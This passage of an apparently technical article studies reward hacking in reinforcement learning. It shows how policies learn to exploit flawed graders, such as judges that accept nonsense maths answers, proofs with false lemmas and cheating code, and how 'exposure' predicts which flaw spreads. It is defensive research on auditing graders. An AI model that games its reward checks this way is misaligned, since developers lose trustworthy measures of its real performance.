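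Correct proofs can be added to the model as one more type. Suppose that 10% of the policy's proofs are correct, that the grader accepts 90% of those, and that the flawed proofs have the same mix as before. The share of correct proofs rises to 70% after one round, 91% after two and 95% after three. The false acceptance rate still climbs to 19% after one round and 52% after two, because training changes the mix of flaws just as it did before, but by then only 9% of the proofs are flawed. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise while the policy is improving rapidly.

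This good outcome requires the grader to accept correct proofs at a higher rate than proofs with any kind of flaw, so false rejections can be more dangerous than they seem. If the grader accepted only half of the correct proofs, their share would peak at 77% after two rounds, then decline and fall below half by the tenth, because the grader accepts 60% of the proofs with false lemmas.

The model also has to produce some correct proofs during training. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, a group of 16 proofs has only a 1.6% chance of including one, so in most groups training will compare flawed proofs only with other flawed proofs.

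The model also fits Zhang's finding that wrong programs did not spread in the programming experiment, since those that passed the weak tests had the same acceptance rate as the right ones.

Real training departs from the model in several ways. Proofs often have more than one flaw, new kinds of flaw can appear, and a grader may accept some false lemmas and reject others. GRPO also pushes the policy away from rejected proofs and changes it in many small steps. Moya and colleagues give a tiny example in which this matters. A policy chooses among a correct response, an accepted error and a rejected response. The verifier accepts the first two equally, so under the filtering model their ratio would stay fixed. Under gradient training, whichever of the two is already more likely pulls ahead. If $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the accepted error and the correct response, the logarithm of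 their ratio changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1 - p_G - p_H)(p_H - p_G).$$

So gradient training can favour a common flaw more strongly than $p(k)\,a(k)^n$ suggests. The example has one prompt and three responses, so it shows only that this can happen.

### The more accurate checker that failed

Tests of a grader usually measure acceptance and leave out propensity. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed what such tests can miss in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with known answers. A program compared each answer with the answer key, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. For the recheck, they tried an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters and a copy of it that they had fine-tuned to check answers.

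The fine-tuned copy did better than the original on a fixed set of difficult answers. It accepted 62% of the correct ones, compared with 49% for the original, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 68%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began to get rewards from the fine-tuned copy for answers that contained no mathematics, and the policy's real performance then fell steeply. This did not happen with the less accurate original.

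But the original model had the same kind of weakness. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of nonsense answer on each checker, and for several kinds, the original model accepted more than a fifth of the answers. They suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the weakness.

An accurate checker can also be hard to exploit. A third checker, xVerify-3B, was more accurate than both of these models and accepted almost no nonsense. When Huang and colleagues used it to train a policy, the rewards it gave stayed within half a percentage point of those from a trusted grader.

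### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues added the missing factor in November 2026. They define the exposure of a flaw as its propensity multiplied by the judge's false acceptance rate for it, which is the product $p(k)\,a(k)$ from the selection model. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses with that flaw per step at the start of training. For example, if a policy writes 256 responses per step, 2.1% of them contain the flaw, and the judge accepts 61% of those, the expected number is about 3.3.

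Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds of non-mathematical response as flaws, most of which they took from Huang and colleagues. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and its only reward came from a judge that compared the policy's final answer with the correct one. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues made them more common by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of those answers with each pattern. They rotated these percentages among the patterns across three versions of the policy, so that a pattern's percentage did not depend on how often the judges accepted it.

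Before training, they measured each judge's acceptance rates on 471 problems and took 4,000 samples from the policy for each level of difficulty. They then did 36 main GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure picked out the pattern that the policy exploited first. The last column gives the chance that an exploited pattern scored higher than an unexploited one in the 24 runs with the four main judges. Guessing would give 0.5.

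| Measure before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | Exploited scored above unexploited |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | same for every pattern in a run | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern to spread had neither the highest propensity nor the highest acceptance rate. Exploitation was if anything more common with the more accurate judges (0.379, last row of the table), although four judges are too few to establish a trend.

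The last column also shows that the false acceptance rate alone did nearly as well as exposure at separating the exploited patterns from the others. This may be partly because the highest dose in this design was only 13 times the lowest, while acceptance rates ranged from zero to about 90%. Natural flaws probably differ much more in propensity, so a test that ignored propensity would probably do worse on them.

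Exposure also explains the puzzle that Huang and colleagues found. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies with the same two checkers, the policy exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs on hard problems, but the original checker in only one of three. That was the only one of the three runs with the original checker in which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92 rewards per step, the lowest level at which any pattern took off in the main runs.

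The time until exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as one would expect if exploitation of a pattern begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards. The fitted line gives about 140 steps for a pattern that initially earns two rewards per step and about 70 for one that earns four. The patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began.

### Predictions made in advance

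A rule can fit old runs and still fail on new ones, so Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four of these, they made the judge automatically reject one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. Predictions of which pattern would spread first were correct in three of the four runs when based on exposure, and in none when based on the false acceptance rate. Blocking the pattern that had spread first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in the other, and then a different pattern spread.

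The failed prediction fits the selection model. The judge accepted 30% of responses with the predicted pattern but also 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage. A score that accounts for this baseline separates exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure does (0.993 against 0.974), though it also did not correctly predict which pattern would win in that run.

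For the other six runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of its two factors predicted the other. Exposure's prediction was correct in all six runs. Exploitation always began within the predicted range of steps, but early in it, at about two thirds of the central estimate.

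### Why only on hard problems

Half of the runs with the four main judges used hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and half used easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems. On the easy ones, patterns that received up to 9.4 rewards per step did not spread.

The explanation lies in how GRPO compares responses. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, giving each accepted response a reward of 1 and each rejected one 0. With the sample standard deviation in the denominator, an accepted response has the advantage

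$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the judges that policies exploited accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems, which gives each accepted response an advantage of nearly 2. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, for an advantage of about 0.75. A nonsense answer that passes therefore gets about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems, where its group contains fewer correct answers. If it is the only accepted response in its group, its advantage is 2.5.

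Proof training often uses problems that the policy can rarely solve, because it has the most to learn from them. The same exposure should therefore be more worrying for olympiad proofs than for routine exercises. The hard and easy problems in this experiment came from somewhat different sources, but the acceptance gap remained when Lyu and colleagues compared problems from a single source.

### The second flaw to spread

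Exposure predicts which pattern spreads first, but not which one dominates at the end. In six runs a second pattern spread after the first, and in every case the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three of the runs with two seeded patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though it had earned fewer than 1.5 rewards per step at the start.

The same thing happens in the proof example. Missing cases have the highest exposure ($0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.020$) and are the most common flaw after one round. False lemmas have an exposure of only 0.012, but after two rounds they appear in 85% of the proofs. Once most proofs in each group have the first flaw, only a flaw with a higher acceptance rate can gain on it.

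A flaw that the judge accepts often can also disappear before it becomes dominant. In one of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had vanished from the policy's responses by the time the other dominated, and it never came back. Predicting the final result therefore requires knowing separately how often the policy produces each flaw and how often the judge accepts it, and having some idea of whether the policy will keep producing the rarer flaw.

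### From nonsense answers to mathematical flaws

All this evidence comes from one small policy, runs of 300 steps, and problems whose answers are whole numbers. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy. Seeding made the nonsense answers thousands of times more common than they would naturally have been, and the three runs without seeding showed no exploitation.

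The flaws are even further from proof grading than the policy is. A nonsense answer is the same on every problem, so a judge's acceptance rate for it means roughly the same thing everywhere. But "false lemma" covers thousands of different statements, and the policy may use one mainly on problems it finds hard, where the grader may also have trouble recognizing it.

This correlation makes the product of the two averages too low. Suppose the policy uses false lemmas in 4% of its proofs on the harder half of the problems and in none on the easier half. Suppose also that the grader accepts 90% of such lemmas on the harder half and 30% on the easier half. The averages are 2% and 60%, and their product is 1.2%. But the share of proofs that contain an accepted false lemma is $\tfrac12 \times 0.04 \times 0.90$, or 1.8%. A tester should calculate exposure for each problem, or at least for each level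 of difficulty, and then average.

Exposure also leaves out what else changes in a proof when a flaw becomes more common. Egashira and colleagues studied this with a checker that accepted any arithmetic answer containing a chosen three-token phrase. When the phrase was common at the start, the policy stopped improving if responses containing it were better than average, and its performance collapsed if they were worse. A phrase that was rare at the start tended to spread if those responses were better than average and fade if they were worse. In proofs, omitting routine algebra might go with good work, and asserting the hardest step without proof might go with bad work.

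Egashira and colleagues also had a checker accept wrong answers that were close to the right one. When they limited this to errors on one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up worse. They attribute this to the one-sided errors steadily pushing the policy towards answers that were too high or too low.

The training procedure can matter as much as the initial rates. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which small models learned to cheat on programming tasks. A model that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its solutions were cheats. Models reached that point sooner when they had more attempts per task or when the tasks went from easy to hard. The learning rate also changed the timing.

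Their simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, cheating and other solutions for each task. In simplified form, each step multiplies these probabilities by one set of numbers and adds another, which makes it a more flexible version of the selection model. After being fitted to ten runs of a small model, the simulator predicted when cheating would take over in eight new set-ups with a larger model, with a typical error of 11%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 24%. But the simulator needs a detector that recognizes cheating in the runs it is fitted to, and no such detector is available for a flaw that gets past a proof grader.

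### Other tests before training

Software engineers look for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to programs that check maths answers, code and tool calls (a model's requests to other software). Ray wrote a deliberately buggy checker for each task and a strict version for comparison. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. An existing open-source maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without properly stating it as the final answer.

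These bugs were easy to find by trial and error. With the buggy maths checker, a random search got a wrong answer accepted within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. A simple optimizer searching for high rewards reached an average reward of 0.97, with only 15% of its answers correct. But the search worked from a fixed list of answer templates, many of which Ray had designed to trigger the bugs. The search therefore measures how easy a loophole is to exploit once it is on the list, but a policy might produce that kind of answer once in a million attempts or never.

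A planted-error test does much the same for proof graders. It estimates acceptance but does not measure propensity. It uses the planted label in place of a strict checker, because nobody has one for prose proofs.

Propensity is hard to measure when it is very low. If a policy makes a flaw once in 100,000 proofs, 4,000 samples will probably contain none. In April 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to address this with importance sampling. The method samples from another source that produces the rare behaviour more often, then weights each sample to correct for the difference. Each successful exploit counts as $p(y)/q(y)$ instead of 1, where $p(y)$ is the policy's probability of the opening $y$ and $q(y)$ is the other source's.

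EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, without any accompanying reasoning. It used the first few words of the copy's reasoning to start the original model's reasoning, then let the original continue. At the first checkpoint, the estimated cheating rate was 3 in a billion, while the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. The estimates became reasonable only when cheating was common enough to measure directly.

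The trend in the estimates was more useful. By the second stage of measurement, it perfectly separated the types of exploit that would eventually exceed a 10% rate from those that wouldn't. EleutherAI calls this task unrealistically easy because it mostly meant identifying which models were learning from examples of cheating. The models also learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

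The estimates were low because most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce cheating code, while the sampled openings were about cheating on purpose. A search for deliberately deceptive proofs could likewise miss accidental flaws, and a policy's first false lemmas will usually be accidental.

Some warning signs appear only during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score computed by directly probing the model on wrong answers that pass the reward check. The score rose about 40 steps before cheating became frequent. A developer could use that rise to decide when to stop a run, but not to choose a grader beforehand.

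### Using audits to correct training

Since verdicts alone cannot show which accepted responses are wrong, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of them and using the results to correct training. Let $g$ be the direction in which ordinary training moves the policy's parameters, and let $p_A$ be the probability of the accepted errors that the audits have found. The correction adds

$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla p_A - \frac{g\cdot\nabla p_A}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

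where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The first term makes the audited errors less likely. The second removes any part of the correction that lies along $g$, so that total acceptance keeps growing at the same rate for the moment. If the verifier accepts every correct response, total acceptance is the probability of a correct response plus that of an accepted error. Whatever probability the correction takes from the errors must then go to correct responses.

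They tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the rest. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were.

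Audits were unusually informative here because there was one main way to cheat, so each audited error helped to correct the rest. Proofs can go wrong in many more ways, and finding a false lemma in geometry may do little to correct for missing cases in number theory. The theorem behind the method assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors and that the verifier never rejects correct work, but proof graders sometimes do.

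Auditing proofs would also take much more work. Each run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 responses. If a grader accepted a fifth of that many proofs, experts would have to read 3,840 proofs to audit a quarter of the accepted ones. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges graded about 5,000 proofs.

An alternative is to replace the grader with a trusted checker in some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that every tenth step was enough when the grader's errors would only have stopped the policy from improving. When the errors would have made performance collapse, they needed the checker in every second step. In most cases the policy kept including whatever triggered the false acceptances, but learned to do so in responses that were also correct.

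### An exposure audit for proofs

These results suggest a way to test a proof grader with a particular policy before training, though it is not an established method and nobody seems to have tried it on proofs. The closest precedent is Zhang's audit of programming tasks, which sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked those that passed the weak tests. The audit flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the stricter tests, compared with 2% on the others.

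The tester would first sample proofs from the policy on the training problems and grade them with the same model, prompt and pass mark as in training. Experts would then read the proofs that the grader accepted and sort the flaws they found by type. Suppose the policy from the earlier example, which cannot solve its problems, writes 4,000 proofs. The grader accepts about 174 of them: 46 with sign errors, 80 with missing cases and 48 with false lemmas. Dividing each count by 4,000 gives the exposure of that flaw directly, including the effect of any tendency for the policy and the grader to fail on the same problems. Proofs with false lemmas make up 28% of what the experts read but only 2% of what the policy wrote, so the experts would have found only three or four in a random sample of 174 proofs.

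Exposure shows which flaw is likely to spread first. To predict which flaws will take over later, the tester also needs the acceptance rate for each type of flaw, which depends on how many proofs of that type the grader rejected. That number is easy to estimate for missing cases, because a random sample of the rejected proofs will contain plenty, but the experts would have to read about 120 rejected proofs to find one with a false lemma.

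Planted errors would be most useful here. The tester could insert 100 false lemmas like the natural ones into correct proofs. If the grader accepted 60, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate would be 50% to 69%. Dividing the exposure of 1.2% by 60% would then give a propensity of 2%. The planted lemmas should appear in the kinds of problems where the policy invents lemmas, and at steps of similar difficulty.

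The tester can check this method using proofs with missing cases, since the grader's acceptance rate for that flaw can be measured on both natural and planted errors. If the grader accepts 5% of the proofs with natural errors and 1% of those with planted ones, the estimate for false lemmas based on planted errors is probably too low as well. The tester should also include correct proofs to see whether the grader accepts them more often than proofs with any type of flaw.

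Experts may overlook the same flaws as the grader, so the tester could add some proofs with planted errors to the proofs the experts check, without telling them which ones. If the experts missed a tenth of the planted errors, they would probably be missing at least a tenth of the natural errors.

The audit would not rule out flaws absent from the sample. If none of 4,000 proofs has a certain accepted flaw, its exposure could still be as high as 0.075%, which would mean 57 rewards in a run of 76,800 proofs. That is fewer than any pattern needed to start spreading quickly in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, but a run ten times as long would reach the range those patterns needed. An adversarial search for flaws that the grader nearly always accepts could show which rare ones are worth looking for in a larger sample.

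Small samples also make the results unreliable on the hardest problems. In Zhang's audit, three tasks that seemed to have no leak turned out to be among the worst. The untrained models had passed the weak tests on these tasks only once or, in one case, four times in 16 attempts, so there were almost no passing attempts to examine. A proof audit will have the same problem wherever the grader accepts very few of the policy's first attempts.

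The tester would have to repeat the audit as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of grading error on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. They cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a strong model's. Two measurements may be too few, because when one pattern replaced another in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the new pattern sometimes began to spread rapidly within 10 or 20 steps of the old one. Experts can't read proofs at that pace, but they could monitor the grader's acceptance rate and read proofs when it rises suddenly. They would still have to check whether the newly accepted proofs are right, since the rate doesn't measure that.

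High exposure alone would not show that training will do harm. Zhang describes the programming audit as measuring "exposure, not final damage". A flaw in a proof may also be harmless if the policy can write correct proofs of the same problem and the grader accepts them.

A small experiment could show whether the method works for mathematical flaws. Researchers could fine-tune a proof-writing policy to make two kinds of flaw at chosen rates, so that exposure predicts one will spread first and the false acceptance rate predicts the other. They would record a prediction, train the policy on problems it can rarely solve, and have experts grade samples from each stage of training. If one of the two flaws spread first in each of six independent runs and exposure predicted it every time, the probability of guessing all six correctly would be 1 in 64.
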